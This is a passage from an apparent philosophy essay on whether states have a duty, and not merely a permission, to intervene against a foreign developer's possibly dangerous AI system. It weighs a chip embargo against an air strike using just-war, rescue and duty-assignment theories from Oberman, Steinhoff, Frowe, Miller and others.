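The draft's Voluntary War would cost more than a state may force its citizens to pay, but the state could try to persuade people to contribute the rest. If the government may campaign for contributions but doesn't have to, the war seems optional. This is probably the best of the three cases. The parrot example concerns what willing donors should spend their money on, not whether a government has to look for donors.

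In the Forever War, nobody knows whether the costs will exceed the limit. Suppose an intervention has an 80% chance of costing each taxpayer in A $100 and a 20% chance of costing $2,000. The average is $480, just under the $500 that each taxpayer owes, but the worst case is four times what they owe. The Cost Principle doesn't specify whether the average or the worst case matters. A defender of Oberman could reply that being unsure whether a war is permissible is different from having a choice about whether to fight it. That seems right, but the defender still needs a rule for uncertain costs, and people will disagree about what it should be.

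In the third case, each of two wars would cost A's taxpayers $300, and A may fight either one but not both, because the combined cost would be too high. A is therefore not required to fight either one in particular, but it would do wrong to fight neither. If one war would save many more people than the other, the reasoning about the baby and the parrot suggests that A must choose that one. A has a real choice only if the two are about equally good.

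The draft concludes that Oberman has to defend further, debatable moral claims, because the Cost Principle isn't enough to rule out optional wars. It doesn't claim that any of these cases is conclusive.

Soldiers who have agreed to risk their lives are a further difficulty for Oberman. Steinhoff imagines an employer with five bodyguards whose contracts let him order them to protect strangers. He can send them into a gunfight to save 25 bystanders, but one bodyguard is certain to die. Steinhoff thinks the employer may give the order but doesn't have to. If he may, the bodyguards' agreement has made it permissible to impose a sacrifice they had no duty to make before they signed.

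A state with a professional army may be in the same position, provided that its soldiers agreed to such missions. Steinhoff doubts that all of them have, since recruits to an army that has never fought for foreigners have no reason to expect to do so. But if they have agreed, and the operation costs taxpayers little, the intervention looks permissible and optional. Oberman's point about dissenting taxpayers doesn't help him here, because they would be paying no more than they owe.

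### The bomber

Bystanders in S haven't agreed to anything, and they are bombed by a government that isn't theirs. Steinhoff uses such people as a counterexample to the Cost Principle, which he takes to forbid imposing a cost on anyone who isn't obliged to bear it. A pilot bombs a military target, such as a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will also kill families next door. He is justified if the mission is important enough. But the families have no duty to let themselves be killed, and Steinhoff thinks they are permitted to defend themselves against him. If so, it is sometimes permissible to impose a cost on people who have no duty to bear it.

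Oberman could deny that the pilot is justified, but then hardly any modern war would be permissible, so it would matter little whether permissible ones are required. He could say instead that the families must accept their deaths, which is very hard to believe.

A better answer is to limit the principle to people whom a state forces to help. When A taxes a woman to pay for a war, it uses her money for other people's benefit. The pilot doesn't use the families, and he would prefer their houses to be empty. The version of the principle in *War and poverty* is already close to this, because it concerns the help that governments may force their citizens to give.

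The bomber case doesn't refute the narrower principle, but the principle doesn't apply to bystanders. A strike might demand of A's people only what they owe and still be optional because it would kill people in S.

### Must we turn the trolley?

An argument by the philosopher Helen Frowe would fill this gap. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A pedestrian can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one trapped workman instead. Most philosophers who think that people have rights against being killed, even for the greater good, say that the pedestrian may pull the lever but doesn't have to. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), Frowe argues that the pedestrian is required to pull it.

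Frowe's main premise is that we must minimise harm to others when we can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable cost. For Frowe, violating a right means infringing it without justification. The pedestrian infringes the workman's right not to be killed, but she doesn't violate it, because saving five people justifies the infringement. Pulling the lever also costs her very little, so she must pull it. Frowe thinks nearly every lesser-evil justification implies a duty in this way.

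Frowe's argument fits with Oberman's. She excuses people from preventing harm when doing so would place an unreasonable burden on them. Oberman holds that a state must not intervene when doing so would burden its people more than they have a duty to bear. Anyone who accepts both views can regard very few interventions as optional, whether the burden falls on the intervening state's own citizens or on bystanders abroad.

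Some critics deny that saving five people justifies killing the workman. Others say that becoming a killer is an unreasonable burden. The second objection is serious when the pedestrian is an ordinary passer-by, but weaker for a government, which can look for pilots willing to fly. *Must we turn the trolley?* (Lillehammer 2023) also defends the usual view that the pedestrian may turn the trolley but isn't required to.

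A more promising reply is that moral reasons may balance only roughly. Frowe accepts that the pedestrian may either turn the trolley or not if the reasons for and against balance exactly. An exact balance would be rare, because saving one more person's leg would tip it. But when reasons balance only roughly, a small difference may not decide between them. A woman torn between becoming a surgeon and becoming a cellist won't usually make up her mind on learning that the hospital pays £500 a year more. In the same way, if the pedestrian may either save five people or spare the workman, adding a sixth person may not settle what she has to do.

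On this account, it might be permissible to turn the trolley to save three people but required only if it would save more than fifteen. (These numbers are only illustrations.) The range in which intervening is optional might be much wider where the infringement is harder to justify. If she could stop the trolley only by pushing the workman in front of it, doing so might be permissible to save 100 people but required only if it would save more than 500.

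Rough balance seems more plausible than Frowe's view for small numbers, since few people think there is an exact number of lives at which a permission to kill someone becomes a duty. For large numbers, the two views agree. If the trolley were about to kill ten thousand people, a pedestrian would need a very strong justification for not pulling the lever.

### The grenade

Steinhoff uses a more vivid example to make killing innocent people harder to accept. Joan is trying to murder Paul and twenty others. Robert can stop her only by throwing a grenade, which will also kill her three-year-old daughter and a passer-by. Steinhoff doubts that Robert has a duty to throw it, even if he is permitted to, since he would be killing a small child rather than letting people die.

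The law on this case varies. According to Steinhoff, most German lawyers think Robert may not throw the grenade, because German law doesn't count killing innocent people as a justified emergency measure. Some American states seem to allow it under a "choice of evils" defence taken from the Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code.

The German rule can't show whether a permission implies a duty, because Germany gives no permission in this case. The American states are a better test. According to Steinhoff, they also impose no duty to throw the grenade, but most of them don't require even easy rescues.

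The example itself is better evidence than the law. Most readers will probably sympathise with Robert if he can't bring himself to kill the child. They may only be excusing him, as we often excuse people who fail to do something terrible that they ought to have done. But many will also think he did no wrong, which Frowe's view can't easily explain if saving 21 people justifies throwing the grenade. Rough balance can explain it, because the reasons for saving 21 people may be strong enough to permit the killing but not to require it. Steinhoff thinks this holds whatever ratio of lives saved to lives lost the permission requires, though that is less convincing if Joan is about to blow up a stadium.

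### An embargo and an air strike

A is considering an embargo on chip exports to S and an air strike on D's data centre. We could infer nothing about the danger from A's freedom to refuse D as a customer. We can infer more from a permission to impose an embargo that puts A's own people out of work, because A must be able to justify the embargo to them. If A may impose these losses only because its people owe it to those in danger to bear them, Oberman's argument implies that A has a duty to impose the embargo.

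Suppose A has 20 million taxpayers, and 4,000 workers in its chip factories lose their jobs because of the embargo. Each loses $60,000 in wages before finding another job, for a total of $240 million. If A compensates them in full out of taxes, each taxpayer pays $12, which is far below any plausible limit on what people owe to prevent mass deaths.

Most of A's taxpayers would be paying for their own safety anyway. Suppose the embargo cuts the chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%, and 100,000 of the million people who might die live in A. Each resident's risk of being killed then falls by about one in 6,250. An American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about one in 3.5 million a year, so Oberman doubts that self-interested Americans who understood the risks would have volunteered to pay for the war in Afghanistan. But they would surely pay $12 for the much larger reduction in risk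 that the embargo brings.

If A didn't compensate the workers, it would be asking 4,000 people to give up a year's wages for everyone else. That may be more than strangers can normally demand. But the workers would have been making parts for a system that may kill a million people, so they are in much the same position as the lock-keeper at his sluice. Compensation is still fairer, and it makes a duty much easier to justify.

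| | Chip embargo | Air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main cost | A's chip workers or, if A compensates them, its taxpayers | Bystanders in S, and A's pilots |
| Do they have a duty to bear it? | Taxpayers do, and workers probably do | Bystanders don't, and pilots do only if they agreed to such missions |
| Can A make up for the loss? | Yes, for about $12 per taxpayer | It can pay the families but not the dead |
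| Can A stop if the cost grows too high? | Yes, by lifting the embargo | Perhaps not, if S retaliates |

The last row is relevant to the problem of uncertain costs. If the embargo turns out to be far more expensive than A expected, A can end it before its people have borne more than their duty requires. By contrast, a government that has bombed another country can't count on being able to stop.

Frowe's argument also supports the embargo more strongly than the strike. If A compensates its workers, the embargo prevents a great deal of expected harm at a reasonable cost and kills nobody, so by her main premise A must impose it. The reply from rough balance hardly affects this result, because preventing 40,000 expected deaths far outweighs a cost of $12 per taxpayer, even if one thinks that five lives and the workman's right not to be killed are roughly balanced.

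A strike on D isn't permissible on A's evidence, so suppose that the evidence were overwhelming and A had tried every milder option. The strike would save 3,000 people and kill 200 bystanders, and S would not retaliate. If killing bystanders is permissible only when it saves at least five times as many people, the strike is permissible, because it would save more than the required 1,000. On Frowe's view, A would then have to carry it out as long as the cost to A was reasonable. But if the reasons for and against a strike are roughly balanced until it saves twenty-five times as many people as it kills, this strike would be a duty only if it saved more than 5,000. Because it would save 3,000, A could bomb the data centre or refuse to.

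Nobody knows the right ratios, and there may not be exact ones. But if a strike would certainly save a million people and kill 200, on both views A would have to carry it out, as long as it could find willing pilots and the burden on its people wasn't unreasonable. So killing bystanders is a duty only when the danger is far greater than the minimum that would permit killing them, and the evidence is far better than an evaluator's estimate of 5%.

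## Which further premises does the argument need?

If A may sometimes choose freely between bombing D's data centre and leaving it alone, we can't rely on the claim that whatever is permissible here is also required. A better argument starts with a measure that A is permitted to take, such as halting its chip deliveries, and adds six premises:

1. A has a pro tanto duty to prevent grave harm to others.
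2. The measure would cost A no more than this duty demands.
3. No other use of the same means would do more good.
4. The evidence of danger is strong enough.
5. The duty falls on A in particular.
6. A has the authority to take the measure.
7. So A must take it.

| Premise | What would make it true | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | People in danger have a claim to A's help, as the drowning boy has to the cyclist's | We owe strangers nothing except not to harm them |
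| Cost | Each taxpayer in A gives up $12 | Many of A's soldiers die |
| Alternatives | Nothing else A could do with the money would protect more people | The same money would save more people elsewhere, or the measure wouldn't work |
| Evidence | Evaluators with a good record have tested the system | A competitor has a hunch |
| Agent | D can't train its system without A's chips | Another state could stop D more easily and is about to |
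| Authority | A's own laws let it control its exports | A plans an air strike that the Security Council hasn't authorised |

Few people reject the duty outright. Tesón, a legal scholar who defends humanitarian intervention, holds that we must sometimes rescue victims of tyranny or anarchy if the burden is reasonable, and even Steinhoff accepts a duty to help when helping is easy. People disagree mostly about the burden, the alternatives and the evidence.

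### How much must a rescuer bear?

The *low-cost proviso* is the claim that one must rescue others only if doing so requires a modest sacrifice. As Glanville recounts, Cicero thought we owe strangers only the help we can give without loss to ourselves, because our resources are small and the number of people in need is endless. Some criminal codes set a similar limit. According to Opinio Juris (2013), Dutch law requires anyone who sees a person in immediate mortal danger to help if they can do so without endangering themselves or others. Someone who refuses can go to prison for up to three months if the person dies.

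What counts as modest probably depends on the stakes. Steinhoff's passer-by may let one stranger die to keep her arm. If losing it would save a million people, many of us would say she ought to give it up, though perhaps not that anyone may take it from her. A state may likewise have to bear more to prevent a mass disaster than a single death. There is presumably still a limit. Glanville thinks we can't expect a state to rescue foreigners if doing so would seriously weaken its ability to protect its own people.

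A compensated chip embargo easily satisfies the proviso, but a war may not, because soldiers die in it. Pattison answers that soldiers may have *role-based duties*, which people take on with a job. For example, we can require a firefighter, but not a passer-by, to enter a burning house. Pattison thinks recruits can now expect humanitarian missions when they enlist.

Steinhoff doubts that all soldiers have agreed to such missions. He also objects that a soldier's role gives him a duty to follow orders, not a duty to save foreigners. If American troops had gone into Rwanda in 1994 on their own initiative, President Clinton would probably have had them court-martialled. Their duty to go would have begun only when he ordered them in, so it can't explain why he had a duty to give the order.

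Pattison also imagines an American president choosing between two ways of intervening in Angola. One will probably kill ten American soldiers. The other puts no Americans at risk but will kill 1,000 Angolan bystanders. Pattison thinks the president should choose the first. Steinhoff agrees but points out that she could also keep the army at home.

Steinhoff is right that a soldier's role doesn't create the government's duty, but it can remove the government's excuse for not intervening. A fire chief can't leave children in a burning school on the grounds that strangers have no claim on his crew's lives, because the crew joined to do this work. Baer (2010) sensibly argues in *The ultimate sacrifice and the ethics of humanitarian intervention* that a government may make people pay for a rescue, and that people who refuse to fund one at tolerable expense act unjustly. On this view, though, the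 government may not conscript people to carry it out, so the soldiers it sends must have volunteered with humanitarian missions in mind. Glanville sees no special problem here, since states ask soldiers to risk their lives in other just wars too. The disagreement matters less for D than for Rwanda. An operation against D would also protect A, so even a recruit who joined only to defend his country couldn't object that he hadn't signed up for it.

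Tan defends demanding duties more directly. He argues that if soldiers had only a limited duty to take risks for foreigners, no humanitarian intervention would even be permissible, presumably because no government would be entitled to send them. Steinhoff replies that soldiers can consent to go, which seems a sufficient answer. Tan's later article, *Humanitarian Intervention as a Duty*, again rejects the objection that intervention demands too much of the people who carry it out. But it assumes that states are already committed to intervening in severe emergencies, a commitment expressed in R2P, and states have made no such commitment about AI disasters.

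Lango tries to avoid the proviso by distinguishing the state from its soldiers. The soldiers' deaths may be too great a sacrifice for them but not for the state, so the state could have a duty to intervene even though each soldier who takes part goes beyond his duty. The philosopher Ned Dobos finds it peculiar to say that a state must do something if its people may refuse to do it. Steinhoff imagines ten bystanders who can save a drowning person only if one of them risks his life. None of them has a duty to take that risk, so Steinhoff concludes that the group has no duty to save the person.

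This seems right when the whole burden falls on one person, but groups can often spread a burden. If ten people can haul the drowning man out with a rope, each loses a few minutes, and they all do wrong if they walk away. A's embargo spreads its burden in the same way once taxpayers compensate the chip workers. Groups can spread even the risk of death. An army that expects to lose ten of its 10,000 soldiers asks each of them to accept a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, whereas Steinhoff's five bodyguards, one of whom is certain to die, each face a one-in-five chance.

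### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Dobos and Steinhoff both argue that aid to the poor saves more lives than war does. Pattison holds that a president should save the greatest number of people unless her duties to her own citizens and soldiers outweigh this. Steinhoff replies that she should then send food and medicine instead of troops. In a variation on his bodyguard example, the gunfight will save 25 people but kill one guard and two or three bystanders. The employer could instead send the guards to pull 70 people out of the water, which will kill nobody. The employer surely doesn't have a duty to choose the gunfight.

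The figures for real wars are less certain. Slate (2013) calculated that the money the United States spent on the Libyan intervention could have saved almost 590,000 lives if spent on mosquito nets, at $1,865 per life. At Oberman's figure of $4,000 per life, it would have saved fewer than half as many. The blog Slate Star Codex replied with a calculation that also counted quality of life. It assumed that life in Libya became about 10% better after Gaddafi fell, in which case the war produced 15.5 million years of healthy life at about $65 each, slightly cheaper than the nets at about $75. But Libya was back in civil war by 2014, so the assumption now looks far too generous.

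Some people think stopping a genocide matters more than preventing the same number of deaths from disease. Steinhoff uses an example from the philosopher Victor Tadros to show that the difference is small. You can walk home by a road where bandits will set wolves on you, or by one where wild wolves will attack you. You might prefer the wild wolves, but you would take the bandits' road if it were even slightly safer. If this is right, a person killed by accident loses nearly as much as one who is murdered. So states can't treat the danger from D as unimportant just because D doesn't want to kill anyone.

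A more practical reply to Dobos and Steinhoff is that money saved by avoiding a war rarely goes to the poor. If a parliament will pay for an intervention but not for mosquito nets, its government's choice may be between intervening and doing nothing. For such a government, the premise about alternatives should cover only the options it is able to carry out. But the voters and legislators who refuse to pay for nets can't use their refusal as an excuse.

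A better alternative may even make a war wrong, not merely optional. *Supererogatory rescues* (Eggert 2023) discusses how carrying out a worse rescue can be wrong even when rescuing nobody would have been permissible. For example, a person who risks a fire to save a parrot instead of a baby acts wrongly.

The argument from alternatives also applies to A's embargo, which would cost $240 million and prevent 40,000 deaths on average, or $6,000 per life. If spent on aid at $4,000 per life, the same money would save 60,000 poor people. But A can do both, because each taxpayer could pay $12 for the embargo and another $12 for aid and still pay far less than the $500 we supposed each owes.

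Steinhoff would answer that saving everyone who could be saved would cost far more than citizens owe, so a government has to choose, and should choose whatever saves the most people. If A's 20 million taxpayers were already giving their full $500 each, or $10 billion in all, to the best aid programmes, A would have a good reason not to divert money to an embargo. Otherwise A can't claim that the poor need the $12. The argument works better against wars because a government can't use the same soldiers twice, and a war can easily use up everything its citizens owe.

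#### If the disaster would also end aid

The reply that mosquito nets are pointless if everyone is about to die is weak by itself. If D's system has a 5% chance of killing everyone soon after A distributes the nets, the expected number of lives the nets save falls only from 60,000 to 57,000.

The size of the disaster matters much more. If the embargo cuts the chance of extinction from 5% to 1%, it saves 320 million of the world's eight billion people on average, far more than aid would. Aid would save more people only if the embargo reduced the chance of extinction by less than about one in 133,000. In a smaller disaster that wrecked ports and power supplies, people far away might die because food and medicine stopped arriving, and A should count those deaths too.

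Dobos and Steinhoff's argument fails if the catastrophe is large enough and the embargo reduces the danger. But A should also compare the embargo with other ways of making D safer. $240 million would pay for many evaluators and much better security for D's servers. If D and S would accept this help, it might reduce the same risk for less money, and then the size of the catastrophe would be no reason to prefer the embargo.

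### How much evidence does a duty need?

A has to decide before anyone knows whether D's system is dangerous. Dorf on Law considers whether it would have been right to bomb the infrastructure of the Holocaust, which might have achieved nothing or killed the prisoners. It concludes that if the best assessment beforehand was that bombing would help, it was unethical not to bomb. On this view, A's duty depends on the evidence it has when it decides. A may therefore be right to halt its deliveries even if D's system turns out to be harmless, and wrong to do nothing even if nobody dies.

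In German law, a person has a duty to rescue only if he is aware that someone needs help. Okumori (2022) describes a case in which a man's friends beat someone in his flat while he was out buying beer. The victim was bleeding, his face was swollen and he had lost teeth, so the Federal Court of Justice held that the man knew the victim needed rescuing. D's possible victims have no visible wounds, so A has only the evaluators' findings to go on.

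Philosophers who write about duties under risk often start with an example Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with any of three drugs. One will partly relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She knows that the partial remedy isn't the best of the three, but she clearly ought to prescribe it.

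A is in a similar position. The best course is to stop D for good if D's system is deadly and to leave D alone if it is harmless. Halting deliveries until inspectors have looked at the system is not the best course in either case, because it is too weak in the first and unnecessary in the second. But it avoids the worst mistakes, so it may be what A has to do.

#### Counting false alarms

We can calculate roughly how sure A has to be. Let *q* be the probability that the evaluators are right. Suppose the halt would prevent *L* deaths on average if they are right, and cause *F* deaths if they are wrong, because it delays useful medicines. Halting saves more lives than it costs if

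*qL* > (1 − *q*)*F*, which is the same as *q* > *F* / (*L* + *F*).

If the evaluators are right, the halt prevents 40,000 deaths on average. Suppose it causes 400 deaths if they are wrong. A should then halt its deliveries if the evaluators have more than about a 1% chance of being right (400 / 40,400). If A instead stopped supplying D for many years, and a mistaken stop would cause 10,000 deaths, the evaluators would need at least a 20% chance of being right (10,000 / 50,000). The standard of proof for intervening therefore rises with the harm a mistaken intervention would do.

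A should ask for more evidence than the bare minimum, though, because it may face many warnings. If it responds to a hundred warnings that each have a 1% chance of being right, it will on average be wrong 99 times. Its responses to the false warnings will cause 39,600 deaths and its response to the sound one will prevent 40,000, so A will have achieved almost nothing. Other governments will also have stopped listening long before the hundredth warning.

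#### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The formula seems to imply that almost any possibility of extinction creates a duty. If *L* is eight billion and *F* is 400, A should act on a one-in-ten-million chance that the danger is real. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fabulous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But however unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Similarly, anyone who wanted A to stop trading with D could describe a larger disaster.

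We can't solve this problem by ignoring all tiny probabilities. The chance that a particular airliner will crash on its next flight is minute, but the airline must still inspect the engines. It has records from millions of flights showing that the risk is real and that inspections reduce it. But no evidence supports the mugger's promise or a made-up story about extinction. An equally unsupported story might give us a reason not to stop D, for example that D, if left alone, will find the cure for a plague that would otherwise kill everyone.

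A tiny probability of harm can create a duty to act when there is good evidence for it. When the probability is only a guess, A has at most a duty to investigate, and only if investigating takes little time or money. A 5% estimate from evaluators who have tested D's system is not tiny, and it rests on evidence, though A should still have someone check it.

#### Preparing before the evidence arrives

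A government can also have duties before there is any particular threat. Fabre, in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, borrows the idea of a *prospective duty* from Chiara Cordelli. Suppose a child is drowning in a deep pond and the only person on the shore can't swim. She has no duty to rescue the child, because she is unable to. But if she could have foreseen that this might well happen, and could easily have learnt to swim, she did wrong by not learning. Fabre uses this argument to defend keeping an army, as long as the burden of doing so isn't too great.

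It applies at least as well to chip exports. A can foresee that one of its customers may someday train a dangerous system, so it should find out where its chips go, pass a law that lets it halt deliveries quickly, and employ people who can read an evaluation. These steps cost little and harm nobody, so they require much less evidence than halting deliveries does. A government that neglected them couldn't later excuse itself by saying it didn't know who had its chips.

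### Duties that don't start from rescuing strangers

The argument so far starts from a duty to prevent harm to others. Someone who thinks we owe foreigners very little may reject that duty, but a government can also have a duty to intervene because its own citizens are in danger, because it helped to create the risk, or because it promised to act.

#### Protecting its own citizens

Fabre holds that we sometimes have a duty to defend our compatriots, whether because they are fellow citizens or simply because they are people at risk of severe harm. Many who deny that we owe much to foreigners accept this duty. The duty also satisfies the low-cost proviso more easily, because people can reasonably bear more for their own protection than for a stranger's.

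The option of spending the money on foreign aid also matters less when a government is protecting its own people. As Steinhoff notes, citizens rightly expect their government to spend its health budget on them and not on the whole world. But A must still consider whether it could protect more of its own people in other ways. If 100,000 of the million people at risk live in A, the embargo prevents 4,000 deaths there on average, at a cost of $60,000 each. Rich countries often spend much more than that to prevent a death on the roads.

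This duty gives A no extra right to kill people in S. A mother may save her own child from a fire before she saves a stranger's, but she may not push the stranger's child into the fire to save hers.

B and C have the same duty to their own citizens but fewer ways to fulfil it. B can press S to admit inspectors. C can do little to stop D, so it may have to prepare for the disaster instead, for example by making sure its hospitals can run without the internet.

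#### Having contributed to the risk

Fabre considers a country that wrongly sells arms to a dictatorship with a record of atrocities. The country can expect that it may later have to protect the victims, and she thinks it must bear a greater burden to do so than a country that sold nothing. She calls this a *reparative* duty, because the country would be making up for a harm it had wrongly helped to cause.

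A's chip sales don't fully fit this description. D has no record of killing anyone, and A had no particular reason to refuse its orders until the evaluation appeared, so the earlier sales were probably innocent. But if A keeps selling now, it is like the dealer who keeps delivering petrol to the man with the cellar. It may then have to accept larger losses than the low-cost proviso would allow, for example by paying to help contain a system that its chips made possible.

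Investors and customers can also contribute to the risk. Suppose B's state pension fund owns a tenth of D, and C's ministries pay D $2 million a year for software. B has helped to pay for the training and will share in the profits, so it should at least use its shareholder votes to demand a pause. C's payments make almost no difference to what D can do, and moving patients' records off D's software with no replacement could easily do the patients more harm than any good it did. A contribution therefore creates a demanding duty only if it is large enough to matter and the contributor knows, or has reason to know, about the danger.

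#### Having promised

Promises can create duties that nobody had before. Steinhoff gives the example of mercenaries who signed a contract to protect a minority. If they have also promised to defend another group, and far more lives are at stake there, he thinks they may defend that group instead, though they would still owe the first group compensation.

States could make similar promises about AI. If A had signed a treaty to stop supplying any developer that failed an agreed evaluation, it couldn't object that halting deliveries would cost more than strangers can demand, because it accepted that cost when it signed. The people the treaty protects could also point to a specific promise that A made. However, a treaty couldn't give A a duty to do something it isn't permitted to do, such as bombing a laboratory in a state that never signed.

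States may sometimes take on such a duty less explicitly. The African Union's founding treaty gives it a right to intervene in member states over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Glanville says the African Union has arguably taken on an obligation to act by claiming this right. That is plausible if others stay away because they expect the African Union to deal with the crisis, much as a swimmer who shouts "I'll get him" has to go in if everyone else then stops trying to help. But claiming a right isn't the same as promising to use it. A, B and C haven't even claimed a right to stop D, and Steinhoff denies that states have to make such promises.

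| Source of the duty | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuing strangers | Applies, because A can greatly reduce the risk for $12 per taxpayer | Applies to pressing S for inspections, if that has a fair chance of working | Requires little, because C has hardly any influence |
| Protecting its own citizens | Applies, and justifies a larger sacrifice | Applies | Applies mostly to preparing for a disaster |
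| Having contributed | Applies if A keeps selling after the evaluation | Applies if B has a large investment in D | Hardly applies, even if C buys D's software |
| Having promised | Only if A signs a treaty | Only if B signs a treaty | Only if C signs a treaty |

Someone who thinks we owe nothing to strangers could still accept that A must halt its deliveries, because continuing them would help endanger A's own people.

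### Compared with Rwanda

In *The Moral Obligation to Intervene in Rwanda*, Kassner argues that states had a conclusive duty to intervene in 1994, so their excuses for staying out failed. The evidence was hardly in doubt once the killing was under way. The difficult premise concerned the burden on the intervening states, because an effective intervention would have endangered their soldiers for people in a country where most of those states had little at stake.

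In D's case, A can act without sending soldiers, and its own people stand to benefit, so the burden on them is much easier to justify than in Rwanda. A also supplies the chips, which gives it a reason to act that most states didn't have in Rwanda. A can control its own exports without anyone's approval, though it would need the Security Council's approval for an attack that isn't self-defence. However, A has to rely on a disputed forecast instead of reports of massacres, and no government has ever seen such a forecast come true.

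The premise about alternatives is easier to meet if AI could cause a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people, because aid to the poor is then no longer a better use of the money. But the premise is also harder to meet in one respect, because it is harder to know whether an intervention will work. Soldiers who reach a church full of refugees can see whom they are protecting, whereas A may halt its deliveries and never find out whether D bought its chips elsewhere or whether D's system would have harmed anyone.

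## Which outside state must act?

A woman cycling alone beside a canal knows that it is up to her to throw a drowning boy a lifebelt. Suppose instead that six people are standing on the bank, all agreeing that someone should help but each waiting for one of the others to do it. In *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, the political philosopher David Miller (2007) cites studies of people who collapse in the street, which found that a victim is more likely to get help from a single passer-by than from six. He suggests three reasons: each bystander takes the others' inaction as a sign that the problem isn't serious, each also takes it as a guide to what people expect of him, and nobody in particular will be to blame if the victim dies.

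The states around D are in much the same position. Michael Walzer, whom Glanville quotes, wrote that "somebody ought to intervene" in such cases, but that no particular state is morally bound to. Walzer calls this an *imperfect duty*. George Lucas, whom Steinhoff quotes, finds R2P "profoundly flawed and deficient", partly because it imposes a strict duty without specifying who has it.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks victims can't effectively claim a right to protection unless the duty to protect them is assigned to someone. If I lend you £50, I can claim it back from you. The people whom D endangers have nobody in particular to claim protection from, so O'Neill would call their right only a "manifesto" right. Miller insists that a right can exist even if nobody has a duty to fulfil it. He describes a "protection gap", in which victims may legitimately demand help and every possible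 rescuer may legitimately refuse because helping would be too great a burden. O'Neill doesn't deny that somebody ought to help the victims, so she and Miller both have reason to want the duty assigned.

### Five ways to choose

Robert Goodin distinguished two ways of assigning responsibility. *Backward-looking* responsibility depends on the past, such as a state's earlier actions or its history with the people in danger. *Forward-looking* responsibility depends on what the state could do for them now.

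A state's causal contribution to the harm, such as A's sale of chips to D, is a backward-looking reason to assign it the duty to act. But a state that contributed may be unable to help, like the brother who pushed the boy into the canal and can't swim.

Another possible reason is benefit, which *Distributing states' duties* (Collins, 2016) defines as gaining from somebody else's bad situation. Suppose D saves $300 million by skimping on containment. B's pension fund owns a tenth of D, so $30 million of the savings belongs to B's pensioners. That is a good reason for B to help pay for safety, but a poor reason to put B in charge of stopping D, since a fund with a tenth of the shares can lose every shareholder vote.

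Special ties can also single out a state. In 2003 President George W. Bush acknowledged that America's "unique history with Liberia" had led people to expect it to end the violence there. Tan notes that people often hold former colonial powers responsible for peace in their old colonies. However, some victims have no ties to a powerful state, and others have ties to several, which can each wait for the others to act. Ties help even less with D, whose system may endanger people in a hundred countries, because nearly every state has ties to some of those people.

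Walzer suggests that the duty may fall most clearly on the country that can act quickly and effectively, according to Nardin's *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect*. This is often a neighbour, as when India intervened in East Pakistan, Tanzania in Uganda and Vietnam in Cambodia. Miller endorses Walzer's maxim, "who can, should". Assigning duties by capacity at least gives them to someone who can help.

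If capacity alone decided which state must act, the same few states would have to do nearly everything. Miller points out that a state's capacity partly reflects its past choices. Switzerland has an army for national defence and little else, and the constitutions of Germany and Japan limit what their forces may do. A country that has paid for a large navy for thirty years would have to rescue refugees on everyone's behalf, while a neighbour that spent the money on tax cuts would not have to help. This may discourage other governments from building ships or training people who can evaluate AI systems.

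Likely effectiveness differs somewhat from capacity. A powerful state may fail because the government of S will never give way to an old enemy, whereas a smaller state that S trusts may succeed. James Pattison's *Humanitarian intervention and the responsibility to protect* (2010) gives priority to the most effective legitimate intervener. He holds that legitimacy depends mainly on effectiveness, but also on whether the intervener acts within moral limits and has the support of its own people and of those it is trying to help. This is probably the best principle for the victims. But effectiveness is hard to predict, and a government that wants to stay out can always say that it would have failed. The duty also tends to fall on the same capable states again and again.

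### Ranking A, B and C

To see how the principles conflict, suppose B's share of D's profits is larger than A's profit on the chips it sells to D. Suppose also that many people in B have relatives across the border in S, that C is far away but shares a language with S, and that A's only tie to S has been trade.

| Principle | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | A, B, C | D trains on A's chips and partly with B's money, while C only buys a little software |
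| Benefit | B, A, C | B gains most from D's work |
| Special ties | B, C, A | B has family ties to S, C has a common language, and A has neither |
| Capacity | A, B, C | A can stop the chips, B can suspend a trade agreement, and C has little that S or D needs |
| Effectiveness | A, B, C | The halt would cut the risk from 5% to 1% |

Miller's *connection theory* assigns the duty to remedy a bad situation according to six ways a state may be connected to it: causal responsibility, outcome responsibility (the result is the state's doing, whether or not it is to blame), moral responsibility (the state is to blame), capacity, benefit and community. In a thesis on the theory, Dzah reads Miller as weighing the six equally and considering them together.

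We could add up each state's places. We leave out moral responsibility, because none of the three states is to blame yet, and rank outcome responsibility the same way as causal responsibility. A comes first three times, second once and third once, for a total of 8. B comes first twice and second three times, which also totals 8. C's total is 14, so A and B tie for the duty.

Adding up rankings is a bad method because it ignores how far ahead each state is. D can't train its system without A's chips, whereas B has only slightly stronger family ties than C. The Broker reads Miller differently, as looking for the strongest connection in the particular case. On that reading, the duty falls on A. Miller admits that plausible norms will sometimes conflict and would distribute the burden arbitrarily. He hopes that states able to intervene will talk to each other and use the norms to choose one of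 them to act.

Pattison would also choose A, if its embargo had enough support, because the embargo is the measure most likely to work. But suppose D has stockpiled two years' worth of chips. The embargo would then come too late, and B's threat to suspend its trade agreement might be the most promising measure left, in which case Pattison would have to choose B. Miller might still choose A, because A's past contribution has not changed.

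Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory may let states that are to blame for causing a harm escape any duty to remedy it. If A has to act because it is the most capable, S seems to escape the consequences of its negligence. We can partly meet this objection by separating who acts from who pays. Pattison's principle is better for deciding who acts, because people in danger need somebody who will succeed. Contribution, blame and benefit are better for dividing the costs, so A could act now and claim its costs from S later. But Brooks notes that no international mechanism holds the responsible states to account, so A may never get its money back.

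### Who has leverage over real developers?

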